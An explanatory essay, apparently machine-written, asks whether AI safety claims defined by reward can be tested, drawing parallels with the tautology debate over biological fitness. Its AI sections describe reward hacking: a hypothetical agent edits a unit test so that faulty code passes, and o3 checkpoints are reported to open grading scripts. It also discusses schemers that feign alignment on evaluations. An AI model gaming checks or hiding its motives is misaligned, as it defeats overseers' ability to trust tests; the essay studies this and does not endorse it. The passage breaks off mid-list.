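# Can safety properties defined by what training or selection rewards be tested?

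## What it means to define a safety property by reward or selection

Many claims about the safety of an AI system describe the system by the process that produced it. People say that a model does what its training rewarded, that it seeks reward, or that it has whatever traits lead developers to keep and release a model. They use such claims to predict how the model will act outside training, where mistakes do more harm. Critics reply that the claims cannot be wrong, because people can describe any behaviour afterwards as what training favoured. Opponents of Darwin made the same complaint about "survival of the fittest", and the philosopher Karl Popper for a time agreed with them. Whether the complaint is fair depends on which of several things the speaker means by "doing what training rewards".

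### Reward, graders and checkpoints

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. A language model receives a task, say a bug to fix, and makes many attempts at it. A grader scores each attempt, and that score is the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In the simplest version the adjustment after one attempt is

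Δθ = η · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | c)

where θ stands for the parameters, R for the reward, πθ(a | c) for the probability that the model makes attempt a in context c, and η for a small step size. The larger the reward, the harder the push towards that attempt. R scales the push and does nothing else: the model does not receive it as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the model to have any notion of reward. The algorithm can also only strengthen attempts that the model actually makes. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, warns that a model with a success rate of 0% on a task cannot climb from there.

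OpenAI has offered developers graders that compare an answer with a reference answer and return a grade between 0 and 1. Some match text, while others run Python code or take a score from another model. The company is now retiring these graders from its fine-tuning service. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code. Developers use a grader as a proxy for what they want, and the proxy can fail. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes code that passes every supplied test but fails on an input that nobody tested. This can happen without any deception if the set of tests is incomplete.

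Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare a series of checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared early and late checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model.

### One agent under four definitions

In a hypothetical example, developers ask a coding agent, a language model that can read and write files and run programs, for a function that rejects impossible dates. One unit test checks that the function rejects 30 February, but the agent's function accepts it. The agent changes the expected answer in the test file so that 30 February counts as valid, then runs the tests again. They all pass and the grader returns 1, but the function is still wrong. The example is plausible because Højmark and colleagues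 found that o3 checkpoints looked for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples on some evaluations.

The claim that an agent does what its grader rewards can be read in at least four ways. The literature has no settled names for these readings, and the grouping below is only for convenience.

On an outcome definition, the remark means that the agent's behaviour obtained reward, which we can settle by checking the training log. If the grader ran its own sealed copy of the tests, the edit made no difference, the score was 0, and the remark is false of that run. The remark is therefore testable even on this minimal reading, but the reading leaves open why the agent edited the file and what it will do next time.

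A historical definition adds that the agent edits tests because earlier training rewarded such edits and so strengthened whatever produces them. This claim can be tested with logs, checkpoints and, if resources allow, a second training run. It would count heavily against the claim if the model edited tests just as often before reinforcement learning began, or if an agent retrained with the test files locked, so that no edit could be rewarded, edited just as often once the files were unlocked. Such results are plausible. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay on how training shapes an AI's aims, notes that current models are still shaped heavily by pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of cheating that would have scored well, because they never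 tried them.

A dispositional definition concerns what the model would do if the rewards were different. Since the model does not read R, it can respond to such a change only through its beliefs about what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues, who base their measure of reward-seeking on this idea, illustrate it with unit tests. A model that believes its reward depends on certain tests may go to great lengths to make them pass, but it would redirect its effort if a cue suggested that the tests no longer counted. If a model kept editing the test file at the same rate after being convinced that the grader now penalises such edits, that would be evidence against this disposition.

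On a mechanistic definition the remark is about the model's internal computation: the model represents its grader, or reward, and that representation helps to produce the edit. Testing this takes tools that read or alter activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it works. In a footnote, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sketches one way to quantify such an influence. Researchers remove the candidate piece of computation, for instance by ablating (deleting) one direction in the activations, and measure how far the model's action probabilities shift:

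Influence = KL( π_ablated(· | c) ‖ π(· | c) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and equals zero when the two are identical. Suppose the agent edits the test in 60% of runs, but in only 10% after researchers remove its representation of the grader. If "edit" and "no edit" are the only two actions, the influence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.55. If the agent edits in 60% of runs either way, the influence is zero, and the edit does not depend on that representation. The essay offers the formula only as an illustration and warns that deleting a direction may not correspond to anything meaningful. Højmark and colleagues cite early evidence of this kind from Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, in which steering the activations against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour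 and lowered its training reward.

In practice, an agent can fit one of these readings but not another. A model can consistently get high reward without representing reward at all, a point that Højmark and colleagues include in their definition, so a high score doesn't show that an agent aims at high scores. If past reward gave an agent a fixed habit of editing any test that fails twice, and the agent keeps that habit after the grader changes, the historical claim is true of it but the dispositional claim is false. Another agent may track its grader closely but guess wrong, so that it edits the test and scores 0.

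### Falsifiability, and three charges that critics run together

Popper gave the best-known account of what makes a claim refutable. He held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation is incompatible with it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). "All As are X" means "no A is not-X", so a single A that is not X contradicts it. Popper called such a contradicting report a basic statement, which places a particular thing at a particular place and time. "In run 412 the agent edited the test after reading that edits score 0" has roughly that form, and it contradicts the claim that the agent edits tests only when it has been given reason to expect reward. Popper admired Einstein for predicting that massive bodies deflect light, since the observations of 1919 could have contradicted him, and complained that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis.

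"Unfalsifiable" is a blunt word, though, and critics of reward-based claims use it for faults that have little in common.

The claim may be true by definition. "Training selects models with the traits that training selects" is a tautology, so no experiment can test it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* comes close to this. Its central principle is that a cognitive pattern (a computation inside the AI that influences its behaviour) gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes it to gain influence. The essay also counts any tendency to choose actions expected to lead to some X as a motivation. A footnote acknowledges that, under this definition, every possible behaviour pursues something, even if only the actions the AI performs. The agent that edits the test is an edit-seeker, but it would have been a repair-seeker if it had repaired the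 function. The essay treats this flexibility as useful because it lets one notation cover both goals and habits. That seems fair, but the testable content then has to come from the essay's causal diagram of what leads to selection. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model (a second model that rates outputs). The diagram implies that an agent that passes only the correct tests will earn less reward than one that also passes the erroneous tests and gets a high score from the reward model. That prediction could turn out to be false for a given training run.

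A circular explanation has a different fault. Suppose someone says that an agent edited the test because editing is rewarded, and their only evidence that editing is rewarded is that the agent did it. Neither claim is a tautology, since either could be false, but the same observation serves as both the thing to explain and the only evidence for the explanation. A reward log or the grader's source code would provide separate evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose an independent check for a related problem, how to tell whether a model that satisfies its training criteria also does what people intended. They test the model against further requirements, drawn independently of the ones used in training.

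A claim may also say something definite that nobody can yet check. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) examines the possibility of schemers, AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Calling a model a schemer makes a drastic prediction about what it will do when a real opportunity arises. But a schemer would pretend to be aligned on tests designed to expose its motives, so good results do little to distinguish it from a model with good motives, especially if researchers cannot examine the model's cognition directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes choices between theories that current evidence leaves open from those that all possible evidence would leave open. As far as anyone has shown, the difficulty with schemers is of the first kind, so better instruments might remove it, though they could not make a tautology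 testable.

### The general argument for untestability

The charges can combine into one argument that no observation could count against the claim "this agent does what its grader rewards". The argument needs five premises, and the four definitions commit people to different premises.

1. *To do what the grader rewards is to behave in ways that obtain reward.* This is the outcome definition. Anyone who holds one of the other three rejects the premise, because each of them requires something more than the reward obtained.

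2. *Training leaves only models whose behaviour obtains high reward.* If so, the outcome claim is true of every model that anyone gets to examine. None of the definitions settles this premise, which is a matter of fact. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* doubts it, on the ground that training does not optimise behaviour without limit and models keep tendencies that cost them reward.

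3. *Rival accounts of the agent predict the same behaviour wherever the grader is at work.* A holder of any of the definitions can grant this for a finished, highly optimised model. According to a follow-up essay of May 2026, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an AI that aims at reward, an AI that wants power later and an AI with a bundle of habits tailored to its training tasks would all cheat when cheating scores best.

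4. *The only evidence is behaviour under the grader.* Someone who holds the outcome definition can accept this, having no use for other evidence. On a historical definition it is false, because earlier checkpoints and repeated training runs are evidence too. On a dispositional definition researchers can change what the model believes about the grader, and on a mechanistic one they can examine its activations.

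5. *A defender of the claim can reinterpret any contrary result.* Perhaps the agent went on editing because it did not believe that edits had stopped paying. No definition gives complete protection against this move.

The premise about rival accounts is weaker than it looks because it covers only accounts on which the agent would do whatever scores best. It excludes an agent that simply wants to give its developers a working function. Højmark and colleagues say that a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In the running example, the grader does not reward the intended behaviour, so the edit is evidence against good intentions, though not conclusive evidence. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that training on faulty tests might leave an AI's wish to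 serve its developers intact and teach it instead that they want hardcoded answers.

The argument also combines two objections that do not support each other. The first is that the claim is trivially true of the models that survive selection, if doing what the grader rewards means obtaining reward and only models that obtain reward survive. The second is that the claim has content but no test, if rival accounts predict the same behaviour wherever anyone is able to look. A critic who starts from the first objection and concludes that reward-seeking is untestable has confused the two. The second objection also fails once researchers find a situation in which the accounts predict different behaviour. Deployment is certainly one, since *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* bases its whole case for caring about motives on the fact that near-identical behaviour in training can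 lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Deployment is a bad place to find out, so the practical problem is to create such a situation earlier and more safely.

### Auxiliary assumptions

Reinterpreting a contrary result is not always an evasion. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis implies nothing observable by itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. It yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, background conditions and much else. Write H for the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliaries and O for the predicted observation:

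If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O. But not O. So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone does not show which assumption is false. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and W. V. O. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general, so it is now called the Duhem-Quine thesis. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth should be, and in 1846 the search led to Neptune. Astronomers also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the anomaly.

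Tests of a dispositional claim about an AI depend heavily on auxiliary assumptions. Suppose developers state in the agent's instructions that edits to the test file now score 0, and the agent keeps editing the file. The claim predicted a change in behaviour only if the agent understood and believed this statement. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt for similar reasons. A model may disbelieve an implausible statement, and a capable one may recognise the set-up as a test and do what it thinks the evaluators want.

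They still ran into a Duhemian failure. They had trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known property, in this case a tendency to please one particular authority such as the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They then trained these models further on invented documents saying that some authority preferred a certain coding style. An organism should have responded most to documents about the authority it served, but it responded about equally whichever authority the documents described. Because the researchers had built in the preference themselves, they had good reason to suspect an auxiliary assumption, that teaching a model what one authority wants doesn't change its beliefs about what other authorities want. The models' written reasoning showed that this assumption was false. One organism that served OpenAI's leadership was taught that EU law favoured a coding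 construction, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the construction. The researchers called this belief transfer and redesigned the experiment so that the preferences of two authorities conflicted.

That repair is more like the proposal of Neptune than that of Vulcan, because the models' reasoning gave evidence for it apart from the failed prediction. Popper objected to repairs that serve only to save a theory, as he thought Marxists had done when their forecasts failed. His remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was to agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory. He accepted that in practice a single contrary result is never enough to refute a theory, and that every test ends with a decision to accept some report as true. Because a model's output varies from run to run, researchers testing the coding agent would have to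 fix in advance how far the rate of edits must fall. They would also have to agree on how to check that the agent absorbed the new information and on which edits count, since an agent that corrects a faulty test has not cheated.

Without such commitments, a claim can gradually lose its content. Quine held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they adjust enough of their other beliefs. "This agent does what its grader rewards" may begin as an ordinary prediction about edits to a test file. But if its defenders respond to each failed prediction by revising what they say the agent took the reward to be, the claim ends up working like a tautology, even though nobody defined it as one.

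## Fitness and the charge that natural selection is a tautology

In evolutionary biology, several eminent people defined the central claim of their own theory in a way that made it a tautology, and some of them saw no harm in this. Darwin's theory of natural selection applies wherever the members of a population vary, offspring inherit the variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Those variants then become more common. The philosopher Herbert Spencer summed this up as "the survival of the fittest", and Darwin came to accept the phrase as more accurate than his own. But the phrase is a tautology if "the fittest" are defined as the organisms that survive and breed, because it then means only that the survivors survive.

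That is an outcome definition, and biologists and philosophers have spent decades looking for a better one. Some of their alternatives give the claim empirical content, while others reintroduce the difficulty elsewhere.

### How the charge arose

Ramsey and Pence's *Fitness*, a survey of the philosophical problems, traces the charge back at least to 1879 and Samuel Butler, a novelist and critic of Darwin. *The tautology problem* (2009), a post on the history of the dispute from the blog Evolving Thoughts, dates the first apparent statement to 1958, which is too late given Butler's date. A reader of the post added that Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, called the survival of the fittest "a mere truism" in 1913.

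The post is more reliable on why biologists came to define fitness by offspring. In a 1958 genetics textbook, Edmund Sinnott, L. C. Dunn and Theodosius Dobzhansky complained that propagandists had misused phrases such as "survival of the fittest". They answered that the fittest organism is just the one with the most children and grandchildren, so fitness implies no merit. A year later, the geneticist Michael Lerner similarly wrote that strength, intelligence and moral goodness do not make an organism fit in Darwin's sense. He also saw that if fitness means leaving offspring, "the fittest leave the most offspring" is a definition and cannot explain any part of evolution.

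Other biologists were less troubled by the charge. J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical population genetics, granted in 1935 that "survival of the fittest" was something of a tautology, but added that most mathematical theorems are too. C. H. Waddington wrote in 1960 that natural selection had turned out to be a tautology but was still a powerful "weapon of explanation". The philosopher Ronald Brady quotes both men with some astonishment in *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged* (1979). He points out that a doctor tells a deaf patient nothing by saying that an impairment of hearing caused his deafness, whereas a torn eardrum would be an explanation.

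Philosophers took up the charge in the 1960s. Brady (1982), in *Dogma and Doubt*, lists ten critics concerned with tautology between 1962 and 1976, including J. J. C. Smart in 1963 and A. R. Manser in 1965. The charge reached the public through the lawyer Norman Macbeth's *Darwin Retried* (1971) and the journalist Tom Bethell, who repeated it in *Harper's* in 1976. That year Robert Peters argued in the biology journal *The American Naturalist* that natural selection is tautological, and so may be useful but cannot explain anything. The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins replied that observation could refute many claims about the history of life. He added that a mathematical treatment of selection shows only what to expect if certain conditions hold, and that whether they hold is a question of fact. According to Evolving Thoughts' *Tautology 3* (2009), Peters, like many others, had confused the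 theory of evolution with the principle of natural selection.

Popper gave the charge more authority than anyone else, because he had made refutability the test of a scientific theory. In his 1974 intellectual autobiography he classed Darwinism as a metaphysical research programme, untestable but a valuable guide to which problems to work on. He gave up the tautology charge in 1978. *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin’s theory of evolution* (Matt, 2010) reprints the passage in which Popper says he has changed his mind about "the testability and logical status" of natural selection and calls the change a recantation. He still held that natural selection also works as a research programme, because it raises detailed problems and indicates what an acceptable solution would look like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes the later Popper as holding that natural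 selection is respectable but untestable, which fits what he wrote before 1978 better than it fits the recantation.

### The argument step by step

According to the principle of natural selection, fitter organisms leave more offspring. Critics define being fitter as leaving more offspring, which turns the principle into the tautology "organisms that leave more offspring leave more offspring". They argue that a tautology cannot explain anything in nature, so Darwin's theory, which has this principle at its core, does not explain anything either.

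The reasoning from these premises is valid, so a defender of the theory has to deny one of them. Defenders most often reject the definition of fitness and replace it with the propensity interpretation. Haldane denied that a tautology must be useless, a reply that the philosopher Elliott Sober later developed much more carefully. Kenneth Waters denied in 1986 that the principle is the core of the theory.

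Defining fitness as the number of offspring an organism actually leaves not only makes the principle empty but also creates what Ramsey and Pence regard as a separate problem. Biologists distinguish selection from genetic drift, which is change in a population that comes about by chance. In a small population, a trait can spread because a storm happened to kill the animals without it. Under this definition, the animals that survived and reproduced were fitter, so biologists can no longer contrast drift with the effects of fitness. This gave them a reason to abandon the definition that didn't depend on the tautology charge.

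### Fitness as a tendency

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity, a tendency of a certain strength to produce offspring. A grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water, because it would dissolve if someone put it in. Fitness is a disposition of the same general kind, except that it makes outcomes more or less probable instead of guaranteeing them. An organism's traits and its environment together give it some chance of leaving no offspring, some chance of leaving one, and so on. In the original version, its fitness is the average of these possible numbers weighted by their chances:

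W = Σ P(n) · n

where P(n) is the probability that the organism leaves n offspring. Suppose the chances are 0.2 for none, 0.1 for one, 0.4 for two and 0.3 for three. Then W = 0 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.8, though no organism will ever have 1.8 offspring.

Philosophers usually explain the idea with an example from Michael Scriven. Identical twins live in the same surroundings. Lightning kills one before it can breed, and the other leaves three offspring. If fitness were the actual number of offspring, the survivor would have been much fitter than its twin, and its fitness would explain its success. Yet the twins had the same genes, bodies and prospects. On the propensity interpretation, both had a fitness of 1.8, and the twin that died was unlucky.

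The number of offspring is then evidence about fitness, but a single case is poor evidence. With the chances above, the average in a group of 4 such organisms would typically differ from 1.8 by about half an offspring, and in a group of 400 by about a twentieth, if their luck is independent. A biologist who has measured a large difference between two types in large populations therefore has good evidence that their propensities differ, while seeing one twin outbreed the other provides almost no evidence of this. Ramsey and Pence point out that estimating an individual's fitness takes many similar organisms in similar environments, which biologists can rarely find.

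A greater tendency to leave offspring can explain why an organism left more of them, though this may still sound as empty as the claim by Molière's doctor that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that dispositions such as magnetism explain things, even though we define them by their effects, because something else about the object makes it magnetic. For fitness, that something else is the organism's relation to its surroundings. Rosenberg argued in *The Supervenience of Biological Concepts* (1978) that fitness supervenes on an organism's physical, behavioural and ecological properties, which means that two organisms cannot differ in fitness unless they also differ in some of those properties. Organisms can, however, differ in these properties and be equally fit. A moth may owe its fitness to dull wings and a mammoth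 to its thick coat, so nobody can translate "fit" into a short list of traits, but in each case biologists can discover what it is about the animal and its environment that makes it fit.

### Why the expected number is not enough

The weighted average turned out to be the wrong measure of fitness in some cases. Suppose each member of type A always leaves exactly 2 offspring and then dies. The number of offspring for type B depends on the weather, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Every member of B leaves 3 offspring in a good generation and 1 in a bad one. Both types have an expected number of 2, so they are equally fit under the original formula.

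Populations grow by multiplication, however. Over one good and one bad generation, B multiplies by 3 × 1 = 3 while A multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4. The long-run growth factors per generation are

A: 2  B: √(3 × 1) ≈ 1.73

After ten generations a single A has 1,024 descendants. A single B has 243 if the weather was good half the time, and it does better than A only if at least seven of the ten generations were good, which happens about 17% of the time. B's average over all possible runs of weather is also 1,024, but only because a few very lucky runs raise it. Ten good generations in a row would give 59,049 descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this example, taken from Brandon, in which good and bad years alternate. It lists A's total after ten generations as 512, which is the figure for nine.

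It matters that all the members of B share their luck. If each drew its 1 or 3 independently, good and bad draws would nearly cancel within each generation, and a large population of B would grow about as fast as A. So one organism's chances over one generation don't determine how its type will do. The number of young doesn't determine it either, because a bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose all of them, while a neighbour with a smaller brood raises every one.

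Brandon's response in 1990 was to subtract a correction:

A*(O, E) = Σ P(n) · n − f(E, σ²)

Here A* is the fitness of organism O in environment E, σ² is the variance in offspring numbers, and f is a function that must be worked out for each case. Variance usually lowers a type's fitness, but it can help where average fitness is low. Beatty and Susan Finsen showed in 1989 that the skew of the distribution also matters. Beatty had helped to propose the propensity interpretation but had become a critic of it by then. Nobody knows how many more terms f might need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the number has no limit, because every reproductive strategy provokes counter-strategies among competitors, and concludes that Brandon's formula is a procedure for measuring fitness rather than a definition of it. The formula has content only when biologists use what they know of the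 environment to choose f before they count descendants. If they could choose f after seeing which type had left more descendants, the principle of natural selection would again be a tautology.

Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey offered a single formula in 2013. They consider every possible line of descent from an organism and ask how fast it grows in the very long run. In slightly simplified notation,

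F = exp( lim (1/t) · E[ ln φ(t) ] ) as t → ∞

where φ(t) is the number of descendants at time t and E averages over the possible lines of descent, weighted by their probability. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so that averaging no longer gives undue weight to a few enormous outcomes. For types A and B the formula yields 2 and about 1.73, as it should. It also ranks an organism that always leaves one offspring above an organism with equal chances of leaving none or two, whose line will almost certainly die out in the end. The formula has its own limits. If every possible line eventually dies out, F is zero, and if numbers fluctuate wildly the limit may not exist. Pence and Ramsey therefore assume, among other things, that population changes are not chaotic.

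### Whether the principle needs to be testable

A better formula makes fitness easier to define, but it doesn't obviously rescue the principle of natural selection. If fitness is a tendency, the principle is that if x is fitter than y, then x will probably have more descendants than y. Waters argued that the propensity interpretation removes the circularity from particular explanations but leaves this general statement either tautological or untestable. If "fitter" means "having the greater tendency to leave descendants", then "will probably have more descendants" seems to repeat the definition. If "probably" is supposed to add a firmer claim about actual numbers, a defender can attribute any count that doesn't fit to chance.

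Waters thought critics who called Darwin's theory empty had wrongly assumed that it consists only of the survival of the fittest. The theory includes the claim that some organisms are fitter than others. Biologists infer greater reproductive success from greater fitness, just as anyone who learns that a coin is biased towards heads expects more heads. That inference needs no special law of nature, so Waters proposed dropping the principle of the survival of the fittest altogether.

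Sober keeps the principle and accepts that it may be true a priori, that is, knowable without observation. He thinks this is harmless because he distinguishes two kinds of law, which he illustrates with physics. Newton's law of gravitation is a source law because it describes where a force comes from, giving the force that two masses exert on each other. "Force equals mass times acceleration" is a consequence law because it gives the effect of a force, whatever the force's origin. Fitness has the same two sides, which Sober describes in an essay on the concept as an ecological descriptor and a mathematical predictor.

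The mathematical side is easy to illustrate. Let type a make up a proportion p of a population, type b the rest, and let their fitnesses be w_a and w_b. If offspring always resemble their parents, nobody migrates or mutates, and chance plays no part, the proportion of type a in the next generation is

p′ = p · w_a / (p · w_a + (1 − p) · w_b)

Suppose b has three sevenths of a's fitness, so w_a = 1 and w_b ≈ 0.43. If the types start out equally common, a will make up 70% of the next generation. The formula behind this figure is a consequence law, and it is arithmetic, so a biologist who counted 50% instead would conclude that one of the conditions had failed or that the fitnesses were wrong, and would not revise the formula.

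Arithmetic does not explain why b has the lower fitness. Perhaps its wings are pale and it rests on dark bark, where birds find it easily. This claim about the source of the fitness difference could be false, since the birds may hunt by sound, or type b may suffer from a parasite common in pale moths. Biologists have no general source law that covers moths, mammoths and oak trees because, as Rosenberg argued, fitness depends on different properties in different organisms. They do have many local claims about sources, which provide most of the empirical content of explanations by natural selection.

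In a 1978 reply to his critics, Peters allowed that specific theories can make predictions when they define fitness independently, for instance as the capacity to burrow. But he objected that if any such theory failed, the general argument would be untouched, because the fittest would still be whichever organisms survived (a reader quotes the passage beneath the second post by Evolving Thoughts). Given the distinction between source and consequence laws, Sober can accept all of this. If burrowing turns out not to help, a source claim is false but the consequence law still holds, just as "force equals mass times acceleration" would still hold if physicists were wrong about the strength of gravity.

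Haldane's comparison with mathematics also seems more defensible than Brady allowed, though only in part. Brady objected that mathematical truths follow from definitions, whereas a causal explanation has to add something to the fact it explains. He was right that a consequence law alone explains nothing about pale moths. But we can use it with an independent finding about birds and bark to calculate how large a change to expect from a given disadvantage, which few people could work out unaided. Some philosophers still doubt that a statement true a priori can describe a cause, and Marc Lange and Rosenberg examined the question at length in 2011.

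### Whether claims about the sources of fitness can fail

In Sober's solution, the empirical content has to come from the source claims, which are what Brady was really criticizing. Brady agreed that Darwin's theory is not a tautology so long as it relates organisms to their environments as cause to effect, but he denied that biologists could identify the cause separately from the effect.

Bethell had raised the same problem with an imaginary wolf. A mutation makes the wolf run faster than the rest of the pack, but its stronger legs strain its heart, and it dies after reaching the food first a few times. Bethell argued that because an animal lives or dies as a whole, nobody can tell whether a trait is beneficial until they see which animals survive, so in practice biologists equate fitness with survival, whatever they say in theory. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould replied that some traits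 are better designs by an engineer's standard, whether or not they spread. A shaggy coat suits a cold climate, and the cold came before the woolly mammoth grew its coat. Brady found no fault in Gould's logic but thought it missed Bethell's complaint, which was that biologists cannot make such engineering judgments about a whole animal. Dobzhansky himself had written in 1975 that no biologist could reliably judge which characters in a given species were useful, neutral or harmful.

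In 1969, John Maynard Smith suggested that a deep-sea fish whose number of luminous dots was always prime would be strong evidence against the theory. Brady objected that the absence of such fish hardly tests it, because people had expected organs to be useful to their owners long before Darwin, and Darwin built his theory to fit that expectation.

Brady's best evidence is an example from ordinary research, which he takes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. It concerns birds that carry food back to the nest one item at a time. Small items provide too little energy to justify the journey, and the largest are too rare to be worth the search. A researcher surveys the available food, calculates which size would bring the greatest net gain in energy, and predicts that the birds will choose it. The birds do prefer larger items, but not as large as predicted. The researcher then suggests that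 the parents cut their search short because predators threaten the young while they are away. Maynard Smith defended this method in 1978, writing that the researcher is testing a particular model of what the birds gain and that "the hypothesis of adaptation is not under test". Brady asked when that hypothesis would ever be tested.

The prediction rested on the auxiliary assumption that only energy matters to the birds. Brady objects that biologists have no disciplined way to check such assumptions. Astronomers could calculate where to look for Neptune, but a biologist who suspects that an unseen factor is disturbing an adaptation has no list of possible factors and no method for adding up their effects, so the search could go on indefinitely.

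This is a serious criticism of researchers who publish a new explanation without testing it, but Brady goes too far when he says that the explanation by predators could not be tested. If predators are responsible, parents whose nests are well protected should choose items closer to the calculated size, and an ecologist could check whether they do. Brady also concedes that the experiments on dark and pale moths, in which the dark form increased, were a success for the theory of selection, and says that nobody had seriously questioned whether some conditions kill some variants more often than others. He considers a more ambitious claim untested, that selection and variation together bring organisms towards the best available design. He admits that the same criticism would fit a good deal of other science.

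Selection is hard to tell from chance without an independent measure of fitness. Suppose that types a and b left offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3 in the past, but leave equal numbers in the latest generation. The past ratio may be a correct estimate of their relative fitness that chance has obscured, or it may be wrong. Older counts can't settle this, because chance may have distorted them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only way out of this regress is to assess fitness by some means other than counting offspring, such as finding out how well each type copes with problems in its environment. This is Gould's engineering standard again, which Frédéric Bouchard and Rosenberg developed in 2004 as ecological fitness.

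Ecological fitness is also difficult to define and measure. An organism faces too many problems to count, there is no common scale for adding up its solutions, and the problems may count as problems only because they affect how many descendants it leaves. Biologists therefore can't fully assess how well a wolf is engineered for its environment, but they don't need such an assessment to test whether wing colour matters to moths. They can measure how easily birds spot each colour on each kind of bark and use this to predict which form will decline where. If the prediction fails repeatedly in large populations, that is evidence against the claim about wing colour, so the claim is not a tautology.

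### What the debate settled

Few philosophers still identify fitness with actual offspring. Ramsey and Pence list the unsuitability of this definition among the key points of their survey, and in 2009 Evolving Thoughts could find only two recent books that treated the tautology problem as unresolved. Hunt, in *Reconsidering the logical structure of the theory of natural selection*, still sees merit in the charge because biologists often describe the theory in a tautological way. He proposes defining natural selection as a theory for predicting and reconstructing evolutionary change from the forces an environment exerts on organisms. Brady thought Darwin had meant something close to this.

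Philosophers disagree about what should replace actual offspring in the definition of fitness. Pence and Ramsey hope for one formula that covers every case. Brandon would accept a schema that biologists fill in differently for each population, which would make natural selection less a law than a set of instructions for building explanations of particular cases. Some philosophers doubt that fitness should be measured by reproduction at all. Certain termites live in partnership with a fungus, and the partnership may adapt without producing anything a biologist could count as its offspring. Bouchard therefore proposes to define the fitness of a lineage by its tendency to persist.

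The sharpest disagreement is over whether fitness causes anything. Defenders of the propensity interpretation usually hold that an organism's fitness helps cause its success. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew argued in 2002 that the fitness values in mathematical models only measure how a population changes. Two populations may have the same distribution of fitness even if one grows because of its sex ratio and the other because of how parents care for their young. If they are right, "this type spread because it was fitter" is shorthand, and the explanation has to name the actual cause, such as the sex ratio or parental care.

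## Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

The cause of a trait's success is harder to identify when that trait always occurs with another. Sober illustrated this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy, in a passage that the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reprints. The toy is a closed cylinder that holds balls of different sizes and a stack of discs with holes in them. The holes get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one, so shaking the toy sorts the balls by size, with the smallest at the bottom. The balls also differ in colour, and the smallest all happen to be green, so shaking collects green balls at the bottom as reliably as small ones. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because balls pass through the holes due to their size. A small red ball would also have fallen to the bottom,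 and a large green one would have stayed near the top.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines both terms. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection for the trait if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. Biologists know many cases of selection of a trait without selection for it. For example, one gene may have two effects on the body, only one of them useful, and both effects then spread. *From Toys to Games* argues against picturing natural selection as a filter but still describes the toy as helpful for explaining such cases.

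People who describe AI training easily confuse the two notions. A developer who says that training selected for honest answers may have shown only that honest answers scored well. Honest answers would also have scored well if the grader rewarded length and they happened to be long.

### Whether natural selection can separate linked traits

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that Darwin's theory cannot justify the notion of selection for a trait. They did not dispute common descent. In an earlier London Review of Books essay, *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, Fodor had distinguished common descent, for which he called the evidence overwhelming, from the theory of natural selection, which he rejected.

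One of their examples is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. In a population where only some animals have hearts, the animals that pump blood are exactly the ones that thump. If hearts spread, most people would say there was selection for pumping but not for thumping. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out the argument against this view in four premises.

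1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, certain claims about what would have happened must be true. Had some animals pumped without thumping and others thumped without pumping, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
2. Only two things could make such claims true: a mind that prefers one trait to the other, or general laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
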